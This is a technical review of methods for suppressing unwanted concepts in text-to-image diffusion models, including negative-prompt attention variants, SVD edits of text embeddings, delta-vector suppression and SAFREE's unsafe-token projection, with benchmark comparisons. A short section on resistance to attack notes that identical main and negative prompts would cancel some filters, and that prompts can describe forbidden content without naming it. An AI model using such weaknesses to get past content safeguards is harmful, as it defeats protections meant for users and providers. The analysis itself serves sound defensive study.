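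In *Supercharged One-step Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Negative Prompts*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested negative prompts on few-step models using simple pairs, such as the prompt "A photo of a person" with the negative prompt "male". When FLUX-schnell, the fast version of FLUX, ran for one step, 44% of images lacked the unwanted feature without a negative prompt and 0% lacked it with one. At four steps, the negative prompt raised the share from 23% to 30%. In a four-step version of SDXL, the share fell from 43% to 14%, so the negative prompt made the unwanted feature more common.

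### Subtracting inside the attention layers

Nguyen and colleagues' solution, NASA (Negative-Away Steer Attention), moves the subtraction from the network's output into its cross-attention layers. In each layer, the image regions' queries read the main prompt's keys and values, which gives a mixture $Z^+$. The same queries then read the negative prompt, which gives $Z^-$. The layer passes on

$$Z^{\text{NASA}} = Z^+ - \alpha Z^-$$

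Both mixtures describe the same regions of the same developing image, so the subtraction happens before there are two separate pictures to blend. On the simple pairs, NASA kept the unwanted feature out of 97% to 100% of images, and Nguyen and colleagues report that it adds only 1.89% more arithmetic. These pairs are easy, however, because a model can satisfy "a person, not male" by drawing a woman.

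The weakness of NASA is that nothing limits the size of the change. Later layers learned to work with features of a certain magnitude, and a large subtraction can take them outside that range. Chen and colleagues found that NASA produced unnatural textures and broken images on FLUX-schnell even at low strength. Their alternative, Normalized Attention Guidance (NAG), first exaggerates the difference between the two mixtures:

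$$\tilde{Z} = Z^+ + \phi\,(Z^+ - Z^-)$$

At each position it then compares the sum of absolute values in $\tilde{Z}$ with that in $Z^+$. If the ratio exceeds a limit $\tau$, it shrinks $\tilde{Z}$ until the ratio equals $\tau$. Finally it blends the result, $\hat{Z}$, with the original:

$$Z^{\text{NAG}} = \alpha\hat{Z} + (1-\alpha)Z^+$$

In the two-number portrait example, let $Z^+$ be $(1, 0.4)$, a portrait with some glasses, and let $Z^-$ be $(0.6, 0.8)$. With the default FLUX settings of $\phi=4$, $\tau=2.5$ and $\alpha=0.25$, the exaggerated mixture is $(2.6, -1.2)$. Its absolute values add up to 2.7 times those of $Z^+$, which is above the limit $\tau$, so NAG shrinks it slightly, to $(2.39, -1.11)$. Blending this with $Z^+$ gives $(1.35, 0.02)$, which keeps the portrait and almost exactly cancels the glasses.

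Without the shrinking and blending, quality deteriorated rapidly once $\phi$ passed 5. But most of Chen and colleagues' measurements used the negative prompt "Low resolution, blurry", so they are of little use for judging how well NAG removes a concept. The same applies to their finding that NAG works about as well when it runs only for the first quarter of the steps. Their user study is more relevant because it used 16 pairs of prompts such as a pet that should not be a cat. Participants clearly preferred NAG to NASA, both for how well the images followed the two prompts and for how they looked.

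NASA and NAG use the same settings for every region of the image. Guo and Du (2025), in *VSF*, wanted the push to be strongest where the unwanted concept is actually appearing. Their method, Value Sign Flip, puts both prompts into one attention calculation and reverses the sign of the negative prompt's values:

$$Z^{\text{VSF}} = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{Q\,[K^+, K^-]^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)[V^+, -\alpha V^-]$$

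The square brackets join the two prompts' tokens into one list. The negative keys keep their sign, so a region that looks like the unwanted concept still attends to it, but then receives the opposite of its usual content. If $W$ is the share of a region's attention that goes to the main prompt, the formula is equivalent to

$$W Z^+ - \alpha(1-W)Z^-$$

With $\alpha = 3.3$, a region that gives the negative prompt 10% of its attention subtracts $0.33\,Z^-$, while one that gives it 1% subtracts $0.033\,Z^-$. The strength also varies by layer and step. After finishing their work, Guo and Du learned of NegPiP, a community project that uses a similar approach.

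In FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5, text and image tokens share attention layers, so the reversed values could leak into the main prompt. To prevent this, Guo and Du insert the negative prompt twice. One copy keeps its normal values and is updated from the image. The other has reversed values, and a mask lets only the image tokens attend to it. They also tried reversing the whole embedding of the negative prompt before it entered the network, but this had almost no effect. They suspect that this reverses the keys too, so the negative prompt acts most strongly on the regions least like the unwanted concept.

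The test of VSF used 200 pairs of prompts generated by OpenAI's o3 model. The negative prompt usually names an essential part of the object in the main prompt, such as the wheels of a bicycle. A multimodal language model judged whether the item in the negative prompt was missing from images made by the eight-step Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo. It was missing from about 20% of images without guidance, 22% with NAG, 32% with NAG at a stronger setting and 38% with NASA. VSF reached 42%, or 55% at a stronger setting, where images followed the main prompt less closely. An ordinary negative prompt in a 28-step model reached 30%.

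### Orthogonal Negative Guidance

Ko and colleagues start from the problem of overlap, which also affects ordinary negative prompts. The features of "easel" and "a painter outdoors" have much in common, and subtracting all of the former damages the scene before the easel disappears. Their method therefore splits $Z^-$ into a part that points along $Z^+$ and a part at right angles to it, and subtracts only the latter:

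$$\hat{Z}^+ = Z^+ - \alpha\left(Z^- - \frac{Z^-\cdot Z^+}{\|Z^+\|^2}Z^+\right)$$

In the portrait example, the fraction is $0.92/1.16$, or about 0.79, so the part of $Z^-$ along $Z^+$ is $(0.79, 0.32)$ and the perpendicular part is $(-0.19, 0.48)$. Subtracting only the perpendicular part, with $\alpha=1$, gives $(1.19, -0.08)$. Subtracting all of $Z^-$ would give $(0.4, -0.4)$ and lose more than half of the portrait.

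The calculation runs separately for each image token and attention head, and only on the information that image tokens receive from the text. The negative branch reuses the main branch's image features. When Ko and colleagues used separate image features for the negative branch, the subtraction left distortions shaped like handbags and lampposts, because objects were no longer in the same places in both branches. When they subtracted all of $Z^-$, the images became noisy before the concept disappeared.

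Their test, DCS-Bench (Diverse Concept Suppression Benchmark), contains 200 pairs of a prompt and something that FLUX-dev tends to add without being asked. Half come from ideas generated by GPT-4o and half from COCO captions. A pair qualified only if the concept appeared in at least two of four images. The pairs fall into six categories:

- 77 concern places or scenes (a bathroom without a bathtub)
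- 47 concern events or actions (a birthday party without balloons)
- 29 concern objects that occur together (a desk without a chair)
- 19 concern the usual member of a broader class (animals in a field, but no deer)
- 18 concern parts of an object (ramen without a boiled egg)
- 10 concern occupations (a doctor without a stethoscope)

A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, classified the concept as present or absent in each image and rated the image from 1 to 5 for its match with the prompt and for quality. On 120 images, its presence labels matched human labels 91% of the time. The comparison also included pipelines that generate an image and then remove the concept with an editing model.

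| Method | Concept absent, FLUX-dev | Prompt match, FLUX-dev | Quality, FLUX-dev | Concept absent, FLUX-schnell | Quality, FLUX-schnell | Seconds per image, FLUX-dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suppression | 14.4% | 4.69 | 4.73 | 24.5% | 4.48 | 25.6 |
| "without …" in the prompt | 3.9% | 4.68 | 4.77 | 4.1% | 4.51 | not reported |
| Ordinary negative prompt | 71.1% | 4.30 | 3.91 | 31.4% | 2.46 | 50.4 |
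| NASA | 66.6% | 4.32 | 4.29 | 66.4% | 4.07 | 47.9 |
| NAG | 66.6% | 4.71 | 4.66 | 58.3% | 4.45 | 45.0 |
| VSF | 41.0% | 3.38 | 3.90 | 26.6% | 4.16 | 29.5 |
| Orthogonal Negative Guidance | 86.9% | 4.64 | 4.63 | 85.3% | 4.39 | 46.7 |
| Editing with Kontext | 49.5% | 4.52 | 4.71 | 52.6% | 4.51 | 78.5 |
| Editing with Qwen-Image-Edit | 71.8% | 4.50 | 4.72 | 71.6% | 4.55 | 153.9 |
| Editing with OmniGen2 | 15.9% | 4.71 | 4.70 | 27.4% | 4.45 | 136.1 |

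Orthogonal Negative Guidance removed the concept most often on both models, with only a small loss of quality. It was least effective for places and events. Writing "without" in the prompt was worse than not trying to suppress the concept.

In a study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, 111 participants confirmed the main result. In each of 2,220 responses, they selected every image that lacked the concept and matched the prompt. They selected 70.8% of the images from Orthogonal Negative Guidance, 52.0% from Qwen-Image-Edit, 46.2% from NAG, and 36.4% each from Kontext and the ordinary negative prompt. The study did not include NASA or VSF.

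VSF came first among the attention methods in Guo and Du's tests and last in Ko and colleagues'. Each team's method won on its own benchmark, and the set-ups differed. Guo and Du tuned VSF for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo. On FLUX-schnell, they first had to exaggerate the negative prompt's embedding by adding eight times its difference from a blank prompt's, which raised the score from 22% to 41%. It is unclear whether Ko and colleagues' VSF baseline included this step. NASA's code was not public, so both teams used a reimplementation. The advantage of Orthogonal Negative Guidance over NAG is better supported, since it appears on two models and in the human study, but the team that developed the method also chose those settings.

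On FLUX-dev, most of these methods save little time over running the whole network twice. Orthogonal Negative Guidance takes 46.7 seconds, about 7% less, and NASA adds 1.89% more arithmetic but makes the run 87% longer. Only VSF, at 29.5 seconds, stays close to the original speed. The editing pipelines average about 123 seconds. The slowdown depends on the architecture. Chen and colleagues found that NAG added 87% to the time per step on FLUX, but 43% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 12% on the video model Wan2.1.

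A developer can also build negative prompting into the student model during distillation. *PP-CFG* (He, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trains few-step versions of Wan2.1 and the image model Qwen-Image with a NASA-style subtraction. The students accept any negative prompt and any guidance strength in one run of the network per step, although the second attention path still adds some computation. On a benchmark of 1,000 cases, the students removed the unwanted concept more often than their slower teachers did. This method doesn't help someone who has a distilled model and cannot retrain it.

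### Resistance to attack

None of the papers on NASA, NAG, VSF and Orthogonal Negative Guidance tests its method against adversarial prompts. DCS-Bench covers only cooperative use, where the prompt does not request the concept being suppressed. The formulas also suggest a weakness when a user does request it. If the main prompt and the negative prompt are identical, $Z^-$ equals $Z^+$. The orthogonal component that Orthogonal Negative Guidance uses and the difference that NAG amplifies are then both zero, so neither method changes the image. Real attack prompts also contain other words, and it is unknown how much protection would remain.

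Such tests do exist for ordinary negative prompts in Stable Diffusion 1.4. *Dynamic VLM-Guided Negative Prompting for Diffusion Models* (2025) used three collections of adversarial prompts and found that a stronger negative prompt let fewer attacks through in all three. Raising the strength from 7.5 to 20 also degraded harmless images, lowering the CLIP score from 0.313 to 0.277 and worsening FID from 107 to 153.

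*Differential Vector Erasure* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for FLUX-dev that is aimed more at providers, and its evaluation does include attack success rate. The method corrects the network's output instead of its attention, which is feasible because FLUX-dev still takes 28 steps. At each step, the network predicts velocities, which point from noise to image, for the target concept and for a harmless substitute. Let $d$ be the direction from the target's velocity to the substitute's, scaled to length one, and let $s = v_{\text{user}}\cdot d$, where $v_{\text{user}}$ is the velocity for the user's prompt. If $s$ is below a threshold $\tau$, the prompt is leading towards the target, and the method adds $\gamma(\tau - s)\,d$ to $v_{\text{user}}$. Otherwise it changes nothing. This requires two extra runs of the network per step for each target concept, unless the provider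 computes average directions in advance.

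## Weakening singular directions of the text embedding

An operator can weaken the target concept inside the text embedding instead of using a negative prompt to push the image away from it during generation. Deleting the vector of the unwanted word is not enough to do this.

Li, van de Weijer and colleagues (2024) tested the prompt "a man without glasses" in *Get What You Want, Not What You Don't*. Stable Diffusion 1.4 almost always gave the man glasses. Across 1,000 images, an object detector's average confidence that glasses were present was 0.819. For "a face without glasses" it was 0.122, so the model's trouble with the word "without" can't be the whole cause. Li and colleagues point to the training data, in which many photographs of men show glasses that the captions do not mention.

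### What the end-of-text embeddings contain

The prompt has four tokens, followed by 72 end-of-text embeddings. The man kept his glasses when Li and colleagues set the vector for "glasses" to zero, and also when they restored it and set all 72 end-of-text embeddings to zero instead. Only deleting both worked, reducing the average detection score to 0.084, but this often changed other parts of the picture.

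This is expected, since every position after a word can carry traces of it. In this prompt "glasses" is the last word, so only the end-of-text embeddings can carry its traces. Li and colleagues tested longer prompts by having ChatGPT add 8, 16 or 32 words of description at the end. After the same double deletion, the detection scores were 0.39, 0.46 and 0.43, presumably because the added words had absorbed some of the meaning of "glasses". Deletion still worked on "A man with a beard wearing glasses and a hat in blue shirt", where most of the words name visible things, so length alone was not the problem. Li and colleagues therefore recommend short prompts that mainly list objects.

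The end-of-text embeddings also repeat one another. Li and colleagues measured this by making them the columns of a matrix and applying singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes the matrix as a sum of independent directions, each with a strength called its singular value. If the embeddings had nothing in common, the sum would need as many directions as there are embeddings. In tests on 100 images, an average of only 7.83 directions was enough to produce nearly the same picture as the full set, with a structural similarity of 0.992 out of 1 and a pixel-level difference too small to notice.

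Li and colleagues also replaced the vectors of a prompt's words with copies of its end-of-text embeddings. For 50 short prompts, the CLIP score fell only from 0.821 to 0.767. With 56 words of description added to each prompt, it fell from 0.806 to 0.704. Most of a prompt's meaning therefore remains without the word vectors.

Independent evidence for this comes from Stable Diffusion 1.5. Yi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, swapped the end-of-text embeddings within each of 1,000 pairs of prompts. The images tended to follow the prompt that supplied the end-of-text embeddings rather than the one that supplied the words, most clearly in their shapes. With the pair "A blue bird" and "A brown chair", for instance, the end-of-text embeddings determined which object appeared. These embeddings had most of their influence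 in the early steps, when the network lays out the picture, so deleting them is likely to disturb the composition.

How many of the 72 vectors the image network uses matters less, but later work suggests that some models use very few. *Padding Tone* (2025) separates the first end-of-text embedding from the padding that follows it. In Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL, replacing the later padding with padding from an empty prompt made almost no difference, while the first end-of-text embedding was nearly enough to generate the image by itself. With everything else blank, the CLIP score was 0.31 in Stable Diffusion 2, compared with 0.33 for the full embedding, and 0.30 in SDXL, compared with 0.34.

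*Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models* (Joo, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a paper on stopping models from copying their training images, gives an example that agrees with this. Removing the first end-of-text embedding turned a requested baby into a group of people, while removing the later padding left the baby in place. The later padding still matters in some models, since images matched their prompts less well when Joo and colleagues reduced its influence as part of their method. There is good reason to edit all the end-of-text embeddings when suppressing a concept in early Stable Diffusion, because any copy left unedited might bring the concept back.

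In FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3, the text encoders put little information into the padding, but the shared attention layers write new information into it while the image develops. *Padding Tone* tested this in FLUX by blanking the prompt's words before every attention layer. The padding alone then produced images with a CLIP score of 0.22, compared with 0.33 for the full prompt and 0.10 for an empty one. In these models, an edit to the embedding before the first step might not last, because later layers could write the concept back in.

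### Soft-weighted regularisation

Li and colleagues wanted to remove the target concept from the end-of-text embeddings without deleting them. Their first stage, which they call soft-weighted regularisation, works as follows:

1. The user marks the positions of the target's words in the prompt, such as "glasses".
2. The software stacks the vectors at those positions and all the end-of-text embeddings into one matrix, $\chi$. The start marker and the prompt's other words stay out of it.
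3. SVD splits the matrix into $\chi = U\Sigma V^T$, where $\Sigma$ holds the singular values.
4. Each singular value $s$ becomes $s\,e^{-s}$.
5. The software rebuilds the matrix with the new values and returns the vectors to their places in the text embedding.

The formula in the fourth step shrinks strong directions the most. A singular value of 5 becomes 0.034, less than 1% of its original size, while a value of 1 becomes 0.368 and a value of 0.1 becomes 0.090, about 90% of its original size. The strongest of these three directions, initially fifty times stronger than the weakest, therefore ends up weaker than it. Li and colleagues adapted the idea from image denoising, which usually assumes the opposite, that weak directions are noise and should shrink the most.

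The formula probably comes close to deleting the strongest direction. If $n$ vectors of length $L$ are nearly identical, the direction they share has a singular value of about $L\sqrt{n}$. For the word "glasses" and 72 end-of-text embeddings, the singular value would be about 8.5 even if each vector had a length of 1, and the formula would multiply it by 0.0002.

The calculation also shows that the formula depends on the scale of the embedding. Doubling the length of every vector would keep their directions and relative lengths the same but change which singular directions the formula suppresses. Li and colleagues tried a version with an adjustable strength, $s\,e^{-\gamma s}$, where $\gamma = 0$ changes nothing and a very large $\gamma$ deletes the whole matrix. In their example, the glasses disappeared once $\gamma$ was high enough.

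### Whether the strongest directions are the target

The method assumes that the strongest directions in the matrix correspond to the target concept. Li and colleagues tested this by setting singular values to zero. Removing the top two directions made glasses or a beard disappear, while removing the bottom 70 left them in the picture. This is good evidence that the strongest directions include the target, but it does not show that they include nothing else. The end-of-text embeddings encode the whole prompt, so one would expect these directions to include the man too.

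A small example makes the problem clearer. Let the first number in a vector stand for "man" and the second for "glasses". Suppose that the word "glasses" has the vector $(0, 1)$ and that all 72 end-of-text embeddings are $(0.8, 0.6)$, a mixture of both. SVD then finds two directions:

| Direction | Singular value | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| $(0.80, 0.61)$ | 8.51 | 0.0002 |
| $(-0.61, 0.80)$ | 0.80 | 0.45 |

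The strongest direction is the meaning of the whole prompt, with more "man" in it than "glasses". The formula reduces every end-of-text embedding to almost nothing, which removes "man" from them along with "glasses". The vector for the word "glasses" becomes $(-0.22, 0.29)$, so it keeps more than a quarter of its original meaning. Real vectors have more components and vary in many more directions, so the word's own vector would probably shrink further. The man would still survive, because the vector for "man" was never in the matrix.

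Some of Li and colleagues' own tests support this. When they multiplied the whole matrix by a constant such as 0.1, a man's hat changed along with the target, which they attribute to the end-of-text embeddings mixing wanted and unwanted content. Setting the top singular values to zero also had unwanted effects on some images. They present the exponential formula as gentler than either alternative, but they support this with only a handful of pictures.

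The results for "a man without glasses" suggest that the edit differs little from deletion. In a further test on 1,000 images, the SVD method lowered the detection score from 0.805 to 0.107, close to the 0.084 from deleting everything. Averaging the end-of-text embeddings, a simpler attempt to isolate the content, lowered it only to 0.627, or to 0.489 when Li and colleagues also deleted the vector for "glasses".

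The strongest directions do not always hold the unwanted part. *CleanStyle* (Feng, Lei and colleagues, 2026) applies a very similar formula to a reference picture whose style the user wants to copy. Objects from that picture sometimes leak into the new image. Feng and colleagues found that the strongest direction mostly carried the style, while the weaker ones carried the leaking objects, so they keep the strongest direction and shrink the rest, multiplying each of their singular values by $e^{-0.01s}$ at full strength. Which directions to weaken depends on what went into the matrix, and Li and colleagues' choice makes sense only because their matrix excludes the words they wanted to keep.

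### Optimising the embedding during generation

The second stage, inference-time text embedding optimisation, continues to adjust the embedding while the image develops. It uses the cross-attention maps of individual words. Let $A_{\text{keep}}$ be the maps for the wanted words and $A_{\text{target}}$ those for the target when the network runs with the original embedding. Let $\hat{A}_{\text{keep}}$ and $\hat{A}_{\text{target}}$ be the same maps with the edited embedding. The method looks for an embedding that minimises

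$$\|\hat{A}_{\text{keep}} - A_{\text{keep}}\|^2 - 0.5\,\|\hat{A}_{\text{target}} - A_{\text{target}}\|^2$$

The first term keeps the wanted words tied to the regions they had before, so that "man" still refers to the same part of the picture. The second term has a minus sign, so the loss falls as attention to the target moves away from its original pattern, even if that attention becomes *stronger*. The SVD step has already weakened the target's vectors, so the optimisation presumably starts in the right direction, but the loss does not guarantee this.

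At each of the first 20 sampling steps, the method starts from the embedding that the SVD step produced and improves it with ten rounds of gradient descent. Both limits came from trial and error. Optimising beyond step 20 produced artifacts, and more than ten rounds per step changed the image in unexpected ways. The image network's weights stay fixed, so this is still a text-side method, but it needs access to the network's attention maps and gradients. It takes at least 35 seconds per image on an RTX 3090 graphics card. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out applications that need quick results, though they expect better engineering to reduce the time.

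They also tried two shortcuts. Setting the attention map for "glasses" to zero did not remove the glasses, as one would expect if other positions in the embedding also carry the word's meaning. Applying the two losses to the values in cross-attention instead of the attention maps made it hard to produce good images.

### How well the two stages work

The main test used 100 captions from COCO, with targets that varied by caption. Unedited images had an average detection score of 0.451 for the target. The SVD step alone lowered this to 0.367. Adding the loss that protects the wanted words lowered it to 0.333, and adding the loss on the target lowered it to 0.132, so most of the suppression came from the optimisation.

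This differs sharply from the glasses experiment, where the SVD method came close to full deletion. The position of the target in the prompt may be part of the reason. In a caption such as "A laptop on sofa", the word "sofa" comes after the target and carries some of the target's meaning, but the SVD step doesn't change its vector. The optimisation can change every vector in the embedding.

The loss that protects the wanted words also weakens suppression. Without it, the detection score was even lower, at 0.069, but structural similarity to the original image fell from 0.552 to 0.407.

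Li and colleagues compared the full method with negative prompts, weight edits and Inst-Inpaint, a model trained to erase objects from pictures. The weight edits were ESD, Concept Ablation, which fine-tunes the model so that prompts with the target produce the same kind of images as prompts without it, and Forget-Me-Not, another fine-tuning method. For cars, they used 50 captions with several seeds each. For artists' styles, they used prompts from the code published with ESD, 50 for Van Gogh and 40 for the digital artist Tyler Edlin. The CLIP scores in the table measure how well the images match the *target*, so lower is better in every column.

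| Method | Varied targets, detection | Car, detection | Van Gogh, CLIP score | Tyler Edlin, CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.451 | 0.664 | 0.877 | 0.741 |
| Negative prompt | 0.141 | 0.513 | 0.804 | 0.744 |
| Inst-Inpaint | 0.174 | 0.236 | not tested | not tested |
| ESD | not tested | 0.222 | 0.729 | 0.695 |
| Concept Ablation | not tested | 0.094 | 0.829 | 0.741 |
| Forget-Me-Not | not tested | 0.587 | 0.839 | 0.750 |
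| SVD step and optimisation | 0.132 | 0.042 | 0.645 | 0.740 |

For varied targets, the difference between the full method's 0.132 and the negative prompt's 0.141 is too small to mean much with 100 captions. The full method did lower the CLIP score for the target further, to 0.665, compared with 0.762 for the negative prompt and 0.823 for unedited images. For cars, it did better than every weight edit and much better than the negative prompt. It also had the best result for Van Gogh. For Tyler Edlin, it had essentially no effect by this measure, and only ESD lowered the score noticeably.

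The comparison with weight edits is somewhat uneven. The text-side method receives the exact words to suppress for each image and takes half a minute per image, whereas a weight edit has to work for any prompt. On the other hand, a model edited to remove cars cannot draw a car for the next user who wants one, which is Li and colleagues' main argument against weight edits.

Li and colleagues also argue that their method preserves the rest of the picture better than a negative prompt does, but their numbers give little support for this. They computed the FID between images before and after suppression and treated a higher value as better, because suppressing an object should change the image. They recognise that damage to the background also raises the FID, and they treat it as a secondary measure. The FID was 176 for the full method and 169 for the negative prompt, so the two changed the images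 by about the same amount.

In the user study, 20 volunteers from a college each answered 20 questions about which of eight images had best suppressed a car. The full method received 159 of the 400 votes, or 40%. Inst-Inpaint received 29%, ESD 16%, and Concept Ablation and the negative prompt 5% each. Concept Ablation did poorly even though its detection score for cars was the second lowest. People may have judged the removal differently from the detector, which is a reason not to rely heavily on small differences in the detection scores.

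The method also works on an existing photograph once a separate technique, null-text inversion, has found a latent that reproduces it. This allowed a much larger test, on the 18,883 images of the GQA-Inpaint dataset. A classifier no longer recognised the erased object in 92.8% of cases, compared with 80.5% for Inst-Inpaint. Inst-Inpaint had the better FID, 5.5 compared with 13.9, but the reference images for that score came from an inpainting program, and Li and colleagues object that these images themselves contain unrealistic patches.

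In everyday use, having to mark words may be a bigger nuisance than the running time. The code released with *Get What You Want, Not What You Don't* requires the user to enter the positions of the target's tokens. One of its examples, which removes Van Gogh's style from a picture of a dog, sets the number of optimisation rounds to zero, leaving only the SVD step. This avoids most of the running time, but the ablation suggests that it would often fail to remove an object.

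### Content that another word implies

The SVD method also requires the prompt to name the target, which is a problem when another word implies the concept. For example, the prompt "A photo of Charlie Chaplin" almost always produces a mustache. A user can add "without a mustache" to give the method vectors to weaken, but the vectors for Chaplin's name remain outside the matrix and cause the mustache to reappear.

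*Translation of Text Embedding via Delta Vector to Suppress Strongly Entangled Content* calls such a concept entangled with the name. In Stable Diffusion, the cross-attention map for "Charlie Chaplin" is strongest around the mustache. The paper therefore changes the vectors of the name itself, using a delta vector, $\delta$, that requires no training. The software encodes the word "mustache" by itself and takes the vector at that word's position. If the target has several tokens, it averages their vectors.

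Because a value is a matrix times a text vector, subtracting from a word's vector subtracts proportionally from its value:

$$W_V(e_w - \alpha\delta) = W_V e_w - \alpha W_V\delta$$

Here $e_w$ is the vector for the name and $\alpha$ is the strength. But subtracting $\delta$ everywhere could also affect parts of the picture that have nothing to do with a mustache. The full method, Selective Suppression with Delta Vector (SSDV), therefore leaves the name's vector in place and adds a modified copy beside it. The copy uses one vector for its key and another for its value:

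$$e_k^* = e_w + 1.3\,\delta \qquad e_v^* = e_w - 1.3\,\delta$$

The key determines which regions attend to the copy, so adding $\delta$ to it makes the regions where a mustache would appear attend to the copy more strongly. Those regions then receive the copy's value, which represents Chaplin with the mustache subtracted. Because the softmax normalizes attention across all text positions, the copy also reduces those regions' attention to the original name. Value Sign Flip, the negative-prompt method for few-step models, uses the same principle.

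The Steve Jobs example shows how the competition works. Let the name have the vector $(1, 0.4)$, a portrait with some glasses, and let $\delta$ for "glasses" be $(0, 1)$. The copy's key is then $(1, 1.7)$ and its value is $(1, -0.9)$. For simplicity, suppose that these vectors serve directly as keys and values and that no other words take part. In the region around the eyes, with a query of $(0, 1)$, the copy gets 79% of the attention and the original 21%. The region receives

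$$0.21\,(1, 0.4) + 0.79\,(1, -0.9) \approx (1, -0.62)$$

The portrait component keeps its full strength and the glasses component becomes negative. A region with the query $(1, 0)$, which has no particular connection with glasses, divides its attention equally and receives $(1, -0.25)$, a weaker push away from glasses.

To limit this spillover, SSDV blends the result with the original image in two places. Inside cross-attention, it keeps only the larger differences between the modified and unmodified outputs. In the latent, it keeps a change only if it is among the largest 10% and lies where attention to the copy is at least 30% of its maximum.

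In an ablation on Stable Diffusion 1.5, changing both the key and the value suppressed the unwanted content more than changing either alone. The average score from another object detector was 0.012 with both changed, compared with 0.049 with only the key changed and 0.037 with only the value changed. When only the key changed, the copy attracted attention to the right region but still supplied the unwanted content. When only the value changed, the original name still attended to the region and restored some of that content.

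### How SSDV compares with the SVD method

The test set for SSDV has ten pairs, with 100 images each from prompts such as "A photo of a bed". The pairs include Steve Jobs and his glasses, Superman and his cape, a bed and its pillows, a shirt and its buttons, and a rhinoceros and its horn. In the Delta Vector paper, the measurement that detected some of the meaning of "glasses" in the embedding of "Steve Jobs" gave a similar result for all ten pairs. Chaplin is not one of the ten, so the only evidence for removing his mustache is example pictures.

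| Method | Detection score | CLIP score for the target | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.314 | 17.60 | – |
| Negative prompt | 0.265 | 16.46 | 4.5% |
| Prompt-to-Prompt | 0.392 | 18.34 | 2.2% |
| SVD step and optimisation | 0.389 | 18.41 | 1.4% |
| SEGA | 0.298 | 17.16 | 3.5% |
| Inst-Inpaint | 0.220 | 17.14 | 1.9% |
| SSDV | 0.113 | 15.92 | 86.5% |

The SVD method left the target more visible than in the unedited images. The method needs the target in the prompt, so its images came from prompts such as "a photo of Steve Jobs without glasses", while the unedited images came from prompts that did not mention glasses. Prompt-to-Prompt, which here reduced the attention to the unwanted word, also needs the target in the prompt and scored almost the same. The comparison does not show how much the SVD method removed relative to unedited images from its own prompts. Still, someone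 who wants a picture of Steve Jobs without glasses would have got slightly better results by leaving the word out of the prompt and using no suppression method.

The SVD method also altered the images more than SSDV did. Its structural similarity to the originals was 0.50, compared with 0.70 for SSDV. It scored 20.1 on BRISQUE, an automatic measure of image quality for which lower is better. That was the worst score of the methods, compared with 17.8 for SSDV and 16.7 for the unedited images.

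The votes came from 50 participants, who chose the image with the most effective suppression. The developers of SSDV selected the pairs, ran the competing methods and chose the samples, so the size of its lead should be treated with some caution. However, they tuned every method for its best scores before choosing the samples. The detector also ranks SSDV above the SVD method. A clear reason for this ranking is that only SSDV changes the vectors of the word that implies the target.

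SSDV is also useful for personalised models, which are fine-tuned on a few photographs of a particular subject. If every photograph of a bowl shows berries in it, the model learns the berries as part of the bowl. The fine-tuning can also distort the model's general knowledge of berries, which makes the ordinary delta vector less accurate. The paper offers a slower alternative that learns $\delta$ from one picture and a mask showing where the unwanted content is. During training, the signs for key and value are both positive, so that $\delta$ learns to reproduce the content. Reversing the sign for the value afterwards removes the content. The learned vector received 73% of votes when compared with the ordinary one. Learning it takes about 30 seconds. The method does not suit styles, because a user cannot mask a style.

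For the best results, the user has to adjust SSDV's strength by hand for each image and target. With blending turned off, raising the strength from 0.4 to 1.0 lowered the target's CLIP score from 17.0 to 16.2 but also moved the images further from the originals. SSDV relies on the separate cross-attention layers of a U-Net, and the Delta Vector paper leaves extending it to transformer models for future work.

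Neither method was designed to resist a user who is trying to get around it, and neither paper reports tests with adversarial prompts. The SVD method must also be given the positions of the target's words, and SSDV must be given the word that implies the target. A user who wants a cleaner portrait can easily supply these, but a provider would have to find them automatically in each new prompt, including prompts that describe the forbidden content without naming it.

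## Projecting flagged tokens out of a concept subspace

*SAFREE* (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, 2024) automatically finds the words that carry the target concept, whereas the SVD method and SSDV rely on the user to identify them. It starts from a list of unsafe phrases, finds the tokens that bring a prompt's meaning closer to those phrases, and replaces the tokens' vectors with versions that carry less of the unsafe meaning. It also has a rule for how long the replacement lasts and a separate correction inside the image network.

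### Finding the tokens

The provider first lists phrases that describe the target concept. For nudity, Shin, Na and colleagues ran SAFREE with 17 phrases, such as "Nudity", "Pornography" and "Erotic Art" (*Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, 2025). The text encoder turns each phrase into one vector, and these vectors form the columns of a matrix $C$. The concept subspace contains every weighted sum of the columns, so 17 phrases cover at most 17 of the embedding's 768 dimensions. SAFREE treats everything in this subspace as unsafe, so the choice of phrases matters. The list for nudity includes "Sexual Orientation", which does not describe explicit imagery.

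The matrix

$$P_C = C(C^TC)^{-1}C^T$$

projects any vector onto the concept subspace, meaning that it finds the closest point there. With $I$ as the identity matrix, $(I-P_C)x$ is what remains of a vector $x$ after subtracting that point, and the length of this remainder is the distance from $x$ to the subspace. The inverse in the formula corrects for overlap between phrases, so that what "Nudity" and "Pornography" have in common does not count twice.

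SAFREE then checks each token $i$ of the prompt:

1. It averages the vectors of all the other tokens, which gives $\bar{p}_{\setminus i}$.
2. It measures the distance from this average to the concept subspace, $d_i = \|(I-P_C)\,\bar{p}_{\setminus i}\|$.
3. It flags the token if $d_i$ is more than 1.01 times the mean of the distances for the other tokens.

If the prompt moves away from the concept when a token is missing, that token was presumably pulling it closer.

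For example, the prompt "foggy battlefield" might have the vectors $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$ for "foggy" and $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$ for "battlefield", where the three numbers stand for landscape, mist and gore. The concept subspace is the gore direction, $(0, 0, 1)$. Removing "battlefield" leaves "foggy", which is at a distance of 1 from the subspace. Removing "foggy" leaves "battlefield", which is at a distance of 0.6. SAFREE flags "battlefield" because 1 is more than $1.01 \times 0.6$, and it does not flag "foggy" because 0.6 is less than $1.01 \times 1$.

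The threshold depends on the other tokens in the prompt rather than on a fixed standard of what is unsafe. A word in a harmless prompt can therefore exceed it just by being slightly closer to the concept than the other words are, while no word exceeds it if all are equally unsafe. Prompt length also matters, because removing one token from a prompt of fifty changes the average much less than removing one from a prompt of five.

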